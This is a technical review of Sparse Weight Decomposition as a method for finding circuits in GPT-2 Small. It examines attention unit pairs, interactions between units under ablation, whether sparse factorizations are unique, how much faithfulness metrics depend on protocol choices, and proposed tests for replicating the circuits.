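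The factorized matrix reproduces this head well, with an average KL of 0.04 between the original and reconstructed attention patterns. The pair lowers the score of the first token, "When", and raises the scores of most later tokens. When Yan and colleagues remove q266 from the queries, most of the attention moves to the first token. The resulting attention patterns have an average KL of 2.50 from the intact reconstruction, and one attention probability changes by 0.775.

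This effect is over 60 times the reconstruction error, and its direction matches the pair's contributions, so inaccurate factors are unlikely to explain it. It is harder to tell what q266 does or how common such units are.

Yan and colleagues report that the pair adds 4.26 to the score on average, but this average is a poor measure of its effect. Attention probabilities come from a softmax, which depends only on differences between scores, so adding 4.26 to every score for a query would change nothing. But adding 5 to the scores of later tokens and subtracting 5 from the first would multiply the odds of attending to a later token instead of the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Franco and colleagues make the same point about their signals, and rank them by their effect on the attention probability after the softmax.

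Removing q266 eliminates its interactions with all 768 key units, so the experiment shows that q266 matters for this head's attention but not how much of its effect comes from k64. Subtracting only the term for q266 and k64 from the attention scores would isolate that pair's contribution.

Attention may move to the first token because removing any large part of the query, whatever information it carried, returns the head to its default behavior. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, note that heads usually attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to contribute at a position, and they exclude these cases from their analysis. Removing other query units that make equally large contributions and comparing the attention patterns would test this explanation. Replacing q266's activation with its average, instead of removing it,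 would also show whether the effect depends on how the activation varies between positions.

In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query component and a key component that, in several heads of the same layer, interact most strongly when two tokens are close together. When they ablated different query components on a set of prompts, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing just the pair's contribution from the attention scores also destroyed this attention in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. The evidence for q266 includes neither check and covers one head on one prompt. Yan and colleagues also don't report whether removing q266 changes the model's prediction after "thanked".

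The screening step could also miss important pairs because, unlike the attribution score, the sizes of the write vectors and the values of |γ| depend partly on how the solver scaled the factors. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each write vector by the length of its read vector. Multiplying by the unit's typical activation would also work.

### Fewer terms with singular vectors

Franco and Crovella expand the same scores differently. They combine a head's query and key weights into a single matrix, Ω, so that the unscaled score for inputs x_t and x_u is x_tΩx_uᵀ. They include the biases by appending a 1 to each input. The SVD of Ω has at most 64 terms in GPT-2 Small, and the score becomes

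Σₖ σₖ(x_t·uₖ)(x_u·vₖ).

Each query direction uₖ interacts with only one key direction vₖ, so there are 64 terms per head instead of 589,824. But these directions are dense, unlike SWD's sparse read vectors.

To find out how many of the 64 terms matter, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four cancel, and the remaining two account for the full score of 14. When a GPT-2 head puts more than half of its attention on one token, usually 20 terms or fewer remain, and often only two or three. Different inputs use different terms. A head that attends to the previous token relies mainly on one term, while a head that looks for repeated tokens uses many, probably because it has to compare whole token representations. Few terms remain on general text too, so the sparsity isn't specific to IOI.

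They then test the directions by intervention. Removing the selected directions from an earlier head's output usually lowers the IOI margin, and strengthening them raises it. As a control, they apply the same interventions to the same number of directions, chosen at random from the terms they didn't select. The interventions typically change the length of the residual vector by less than 1%.

SWD's attention analysis has no comparable measurement of how many terms a score needs, but applying the same cancellation rule to SWD's pairs would provide one. If a typical score needs thousands of pairs, SWD's sparse connections would do little to explain why a head attends to a particular token, and singular vectors would be the better choice.

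### How much units interact

Ablating a single unit shows its role clearly only if the result doesn't depend much on the other units. Yan and colleagues examine this for both matrices of the layer-8 MLP. GPT-2 applies a nonlinear function, GELU, between the two matrices, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero.

Units in the output matrix act after GELU, so their contributions to the layer's output simply add up. They can still be correlated. For two units with activations zᵢ and zⱼ and write vectors bᵢ and bⱼ, the correlation between their full contributions is

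corr(zᵢ, zⱼ) × cos(bᵢ, bⱼ).

The contributions are strongly correlated only if both factors are far from zero. Yan and colleagues measure all pairs of the 768 units at s = 0.75 on 2,048 tokens of held-out text.

| Absolute value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Correlation between activations | 0.207 |
| Cosine similarity of write vectors | 0.071 |
| Correlation between full contributions | 0.0049 |

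Most pairs of contributions are therefore nearly uncorrelated. The strongest exception is c373 and c481, with a correlation of 0.345. Their activations tend to have opposite signs, but their write vectors also point in roughly opposite directions, so they tend to push the output in the same direction.

These low correlations are weak evidence about whether the units are meaningful parts of the model. The cosine similarity between random directions in a 768-dimensional space has a standard deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036, which puts the 95th percentile of its absolute value at 0.071, the same as the measured value. The write vectors therefore overlap about as much as random vectors would, and this alone keeps most of the correlations small.

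The average squared change from removing two units together is the sum of their separate average squared changes plus a term proportional to the correlation between their contributions. For two equally large contributions, a correlation of 0.0049 adds about 0.5% to the sum, and a correlation of 0.345 adds about 35%. Small correlations can add up in large groups. If 100 equal units all had pairwise correlations of +0.005, removing them together would cause a squared change about 50% larger than the sum of the separate ones. If the correlations had mixed signs, much of this increase would cancel.

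Units in the input matrix act before GELU, so they can interact more directly. Suppose two units each subtract 2 from a neuron's input, and the rest of the network adds 1, for a total of −3. With max(0, x) in place of GELU for simplicity, the output is 0. Removing either unit raises the input to −1, so the output stays at 0. Removing both raises the input to 1, and the output becomes 1. Removing units one at a time would therefore not show that the two together keep the neuron off.

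The separate effects of two units can also add up to more than their joint effect. If each unit adds 2 and the rest of the network subtracts 3, the output is 1. Removing either unit or both brings the output to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2, while the joint effect is 1.

Yan and colleagues measure this kind of departure from additivity. With h for the full input to GELU and cᵢ and cⱼ for the units' contributions, they compute

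Δᵢⱼ = GELU(h) − GELU(h − cᵢ) − GELU(h − cⱼ) + GELU(h − cᵢ − cⱼ).

This equals the sum of the two separate effects minus the joint effect. They pass it through the MLP's output matrix, take its root mean square (RMS) size over 8,192 tokens, and divide by the geometric mean of the RMS sizes of the units' separate effects. A ratio of 0 means that the effects add up exactly. They compute this ratio for all 8,128 pairs of the 128 units with the largest estimated effects, out of 1,536.

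The median ratio is 0.089, the 95th percentile is 0.132, and the maximum is 0.221. For the strongest pair, c431 and c1498, the RMS sizes are 11.1 and 8.1 for the separate effects and 2.1 for the interaction. About a quarter of the pairs have a ratio of at least 0.10, but only four reach 0.20.

A ratio of 0.089 is small enough to ignore in most cases for one pair, but it may not be for larger groups, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of units. If all units have effects of the same size, and the effects and interactions all point in unrelated directions, the ratio of the total interaction to the total of the separate effects is roughly 0.089 × √((k − 1)/2) for k units. This gives 0.19 for 10 units and 0.63 for 100. Interactions that tend to point in the same direction would add up faster, and the estimate ignores interactions among three or more units.

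Units rarely interact if they are rarely active at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of the interactions between VPD components, based on how often two components are active together and how strongly they connect to the same neurons. In the first layer's MLP, most pairs interact weakly, and many of the stronger interactions are within groups of related components or involve a few components that interact with nearly all the others. In SWD, practically all units are active on every input, so their interactions are not limited in this way.

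### When to ablate units in groups

Ablating the units in one MLP output matrix one at a time is a good way to measure what each adds to the layer's output. Ablating correlated pairs together, such as c373 and c481, is also worthwhile. The effect on the model's answer is less certain, because later layers are nonlinear and may compensate for a missing unit.

Single ablations can rank units in an MLP input matrix, but a claim about a whole circuit should rest on ablating all its units together. In layer 8, c431, c928, c1140 and c1498 appear repeatedly among the strongest interactions, so it makes sense to test them together with the units they interact with most.

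Query and key units multiply each other, so adding up their separate effects counts some contributions twice. If a pair contributes 4 to an attention score, removing either unit or both takes away the same 4, but adding the two separate effects counts it as 8.

Similar overlaps can occur between layers. When Franco and Crovella ablated several connections in their IOI circuit, the effects of removing connections on parallel paths often added up, but those of removing connections in series often didn't. Two units in series may carry the same information at different stages, so removing the second would do little extra damage once the first is gone.

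A simple check on a circuit of k units is to ablate each unit separately and then the whole circuit, which takes k + 1 runs over the task prompts. If the separate necessity drops add up to roughly the joint drop, the single-unit results give a reasonable account of the circuit. If they add up to more, the units' effects overlap. If the joint drop is clearly larger than the sum, this suggests that some units can substitute for others, so ablating them one at a time would understate their importance.

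## Whether the same circuit would be found again

Two researchers could apply SWD to the same matrix, get equally accurate factors, and still find different circuits. Their units might differ, because a matrix can have many sparse factorizations. Even with identical units, they might select different ones for the circuit, because the selection depends on how the units are ranked and ablated.

### Two sets of units for one matrix

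The 16 by 16 Hadamard matrix, for example, equals both (H₄ ⊗ I₄)(I₄ ⊗ H₄) and (I₄ ⊗ H₄)(H₄ ⊗ I₄), because the two factors commute. Both factorizations have 128 nonzeros and 16 units, each with four reads and four writes, but the units connect different coordinates.

| Version | Unit 1 reads inputs | Unit 1 writes to outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spaced reads: (H₄ ⊗ I₄)(I₄ ⊗ H₄) | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
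| Block reads: (I₄ ⊗ H₄)(H₄ ⊗ I₄) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 9, 13 |

Ablating unit 1 therefore has different effects in the two versions. If h₅ is the only nonzero input, setting unit 1 to zero changes outputs 1 to 4 in the spaced version and changes nothing in the block version. Renumbering the units wouldn't make the versions match, because no unit in one version reads the same four inputs as any unit in the other.

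Circuit size also depends on the version. Suppose a task depends only on outputs 1 to 4. In the spaced version, only four units write to those outputs, so the circuit has 32 edges. In the block version, every unit writes to one of them, so the circuit needs all 16 units and 128 edges. If instead only inputs 1 to 4 vary in the task, the block version needs four units and the spaced version needs 16.

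H₄ is a Kronecker product of two 2 by 2 Hadamard matrices. Dividing the four small matrices between the factors in other ways gives four more exact factorizations with the same sparsity. SWD's objective is zero for all six with any calibration text, so minimizing it does not favor any one of them. A trained matrix is unlikely to have exact ties like these, but it may have many different factorizations with nearly the same error.

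### When a sparse factorization is unique

Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, work out when a matrix has only one sparse factorization. They ignore the order of the units and any rescaling that multiplies a unit's read vector by some number and divides its write vector by the same number. A factorization is identifiable if every other one that satisfies the same sparsity constraints differs from it only in these ways. Apart from degenerate cases, such as a unit with reads but no writes, this means the matrix splits into rank-one pieces aᵢbᵢ of the allowed shapes in only one way.

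Two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for the pieces to be unique:

1. **Supports.** Any allowed pattern of nonzeros that can reproduce the matrix exactly must include the positions that the original units use, after reordering.
2. **Values.** For any allowed pattern that includes those positions, only one set of rank-one pieces adds up to the matrix.

The Hadamard matrix fails the support condition because the block pattern reproduces it without including the positions of the spaced units. It meets the condition on values because exactly one unit covers each entry, so every entry of every piece can be read directly from the matrix.

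For factors with overlapping units, the condition on values is harder to check. Zheng and colleagues prove that it requires linear independence among the read vectors of the units that may write to each output, and among the write vectors of the units that may read each input. (Units with proportional vectors count once, and their pieces must not overlap.) In the GPT-2 factors at s = 0.5, about 192 units write to each output and 336 read each input. The read vectors have 3,072 dimensions and the write vectors 768, so independence is possible in both cases. Anyone who fits the factors could calculate the ranks to see whether the condition holds.

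Passing that check wouldn't prove uniqueness. Zheng and colleagues give a sufficient test for it, which starts from the matrix entries that only one unit covers. Those entries give part of the unit's piece, and because the piece has rank one, they can determine the rest. Completed pieces can then help to fill in others. In the main GPT-2 factors, about 84 units cover an average entry, so the test has almost nothing to start from. Even at s = 0.875, where the average is 12, randomly placed nonzeros would leave only about 160 of the 2.36 million entries covered by a single unit. A separate sufficient condition for the supports requires that units never overlap, but SWD's units do.

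These guarantees therefore don't apply to SWD, although its factors could still be unique. The guarantees are also for exact factorizations, whereas AB only approximates W. Even if a single pair of factors had the lowest error, another pair with slightly higher error could have quite different units.

Fixing the positions of the nonzeros in advance would remove much of the ambiguity. *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2021) does this for matrices with a known structure, where only the scaling of the units remains free. For a trained matrix, however, nobody knows the right positions beforehand.

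Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish identifiability. They write that the units can depend on the objective, the calibration text, the initialization and the sparsity budget. They recommend treating the circuits as explanations specific to a task and a protocol.

### How the protocol changes the answer

With the units fixed, the result still depends on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices in an ablation experiment:

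- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to intervene on parts, connections or whole paths;
- what value to substitute;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy a signal or restore one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination of methodological choices. The paper concludes that a faithfulness score depends on these choices as well as on the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

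Changing the ablation method can greatly affect a circuit's score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally ablates a connection by copying in its activation from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. Circuits that still score well under a different ablation method generally keep most of the model's connections. SWD may have the same problem because it looks for small circuits and uses docstring as one of its tasks.

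Changing the ablation method can also change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This difference was statistically significant in every model when the ablation used activations from other prompts, but not in any model with mean ablation, and it disappeared with zero ablation.

Test results also depend on the circuit's level of detail. For models with at least 410 million parameters, the same paper reports that circuits keep 35–90% accuracy when zero ablation removes whole unselected components, but at most 0.5% when it removes individual unselected connections. Ablating whole components is more lenient because each selected component keeps all its outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) finds a sufficiency of 0.35 for a circuit of large components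 and 0.24 for a circuit of neurons for the same behaviour, although both score a perfect 1.00 on a patching test. SWD keeps or ablates whole units and counts all their edges within the layer, so its edge count for that layer matches what it tests. Anyone who trims a unit's weaker edges to get a smaller circuit would need to repeat the ablations.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, study the choices made after ablation. They train eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of synthetic logic proofs, then compare a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. For each model, they list the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. On examples that both models solve, the lists have an average Jaccard overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.666,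 which corresponds to sharing about eight heads out of ten.

However, the apparent agreement came almost entirely from the tie-breaking rule. Many heads have equal scores, and the original rule breaks ties by head number. With random tie-breaking, the overlap falls to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten. A separate analysis of individual weights, which has no ties, gives an overlap of 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

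Yan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that exact circuits can change "even when coarser summaries remain stable". Both papers list Jie Fu as an author. The attention-head result shows that a coarse summary can look stable for an uninteresting reason. The ordering of differently trained models by circuit size held up better, staying the same when Sheng and Fu changed how they represented attention.

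Even the ordering of models by circuit size depends on the pruning threshold. Sheng and Fu look for the smallest circuit whose loss stays within a set threshold. Models first trained only on simple proofs have the largest circuits at thresholds from 0.08 to 0.20, but at 0.04 the largest circuits are in models first trained on a mix of simple and compound proofs. The result at 0.04 is weak evidence that the ordering reverses, because only 30% of the searches found a circuit that met that threshold. Yan and colleagues reduce their dependence on any one threshold by reporting circuit sizes for a range of sufficiency and necessity levels.

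### What a fixed protocol secures

In response to these concerns, Yan and colleagues say they hold the task data, ranking rule, ablation method, top-k evaluation and edge counting fixed across methods. This rules out some unfair comparisons. If SWD needs fewer edges than a transcoder, that can't be because SWD had an easier ablation or different prompts.

A fixed protocol can still suit one method better than another. For example, a more thorough search might shrink transcoder circuits more than SWD circuits and narrow the gap. SWD keeps its advantage in edges in the zero-ablation rerun, but that rerun changes only one of the six choices and reuses the same rankings and top-k sets. Yan and colleagues accept that their results don't establish that other protocols would give the same outcome.

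The protocol does not measure variation between fits. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, the README of the code release, the circuit comparisons use one fixed checkpoint per method, and only the random dense control averages over several factorizations. In the greater-than result, SWD needs about 16 units and the transcoder 48. Nobody has published how much the SWD count varies between fits, but if it ranged from 12 to 24, for example, the transcoder's 48 units would be two to four times as many.

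By early October 2026, two months after the paper appeared, no independent replication, review or application of SWD was known. A replication has to refit the factors and repeat the ablations, because redrawing the plots from the result tables in the code release would confirm only the plotting. The main GPT-2 matrix is the natural place to start, since it needs only 16,384 calibration tokens.

### Refitting the factors

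The most direct test of stability is to fit the same matrix again under different conditions and look for the same units. Rerunning the published settings on the same text isn't enough, because the solver always starts B as the identity matrix and so should return the same factors apart from rounding.

Units from two fits can be compared by their effects on ordinary text. For unit i in one fit and unit j in the other, the similarity is

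corr(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) × cos(bᵢ, b′ⱼ),

which is 1 if the two contributions always vary in proportion. A standard assignment algorithm can then pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Searching 768 candidates for the best match will produce some similarity by chance, so the result needs a baseline. One way to get it would be to match the SWD units to those of a random dense factorization. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, for example, the most important groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but for the sparse model, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77.

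| Change to the fit | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Another FineWeb-Edu sample of the same size | Most of the circuit's units match no better than the baseline |
| Text closer to the task, such as Python for docstring | Matches are much worse than between two FineWeb-Edu samples |
| s = 0.75 instead of 0.5 | Matched read vectors typically have a cosine similarity below 0.65 |
| A different starting point for B | Most of the circuit's units match no better than the baseline |

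The 0.65 limit comes from the number of reads. An average unit has 1,344 reads at s = 0.5 and 576 at s = 0.75. If it dropped its weakest reads and left the others unchanged, the old and new read vectors would have a cosine similarity of at least √(576/1,344), or 0.65. A lower value means the unit has changed in some other way.

The new starting point has to change the connections, because starting from a reordered identity matrix would only renumber the units. One alternative is to group the outputs into pairs and start with two units per pair, one writing (1, 1)/√2 and the other (1, −1)/√2, with A adjusted to match.

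If the units from two fits don't match, the circuits may still do the same thing. A researcher can check by selecting a circuit from each fit by the same rule and adding up the selected units' contributions, (zᵢ − μᵢ)bᵢ, on the test prompts. If the totals are nearly equal, the two fits divide one computation differently, and only claims about the whole circuit hold across fits. If the totals differ substantially and both circuits pass the ablation tests, there are at least two competing explanations of how the layer performs the task.

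### Transferring the ablation to the original matrix

Yan and colleagues test circuits inside the replacement model, but the same ablation is possible in the original. For a circuit S, the layer's output becomes

hW − Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)bᵢ, summed over the units in S.

This removes the variation that the selected units account for and leaves everything else in W, including the part that AB does not reproduce. The necessity drop in the original model should be about the same as in the replacement. If ablating the circuit lowers the margin by 1.2 in the replacement but only 0.3 in the original, the circuit describes the replacement much better than the original.

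The sufficiency test should also replace the error term h(W − AB) with its average, along with the unselected units, because the error term can carry task information around the circuit. The test should then divide the resulting margin by the original model's margin, not the replacement model's. A circuit fails if its margin is sufficient relative to the replacement model's but well below the original model's.

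If replacing only the error term with its average lowers the original model's margin as much as ablating the circuit does, the factorization has left out something important for the task, even if its average loss on web text is excellent.

### Testing on shifted prompts

The published test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. A harder test would keep the task but change the prompts, using new sentence templates for IOI, a different documentation style for docstring, other events and centuries for greater-than, or less common names for the pronoun task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that an extracted circuit may vary with the input data and calls this kind of sensitivity an open challenge.

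Changed prompts can test a circuit only if the original model still shows the behaviour on them. One group of Sheng and Fu's models solved 95.8% of familiar proof problems, but only 0.5% when the distracting premises changed and 2.9% when the goal came first, so prompts like these can't test a circuit from those models. If the original keeps its margin but the replacement loses it, the factorization is at fault.

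If both models still do the task, the researcher can keep the selected units fixed, recalculate the average activations on the shifted prompts so that outdated averages don't cause a failure, and repeat the ablations. The researcher should again measure sufficiency relative to the empty circuit. The circuit fails if it does no better than random units with the same number of edges, or if a new ranking on the shifted prompts gives an equally small circuit that works much better and shares few units with the old one.
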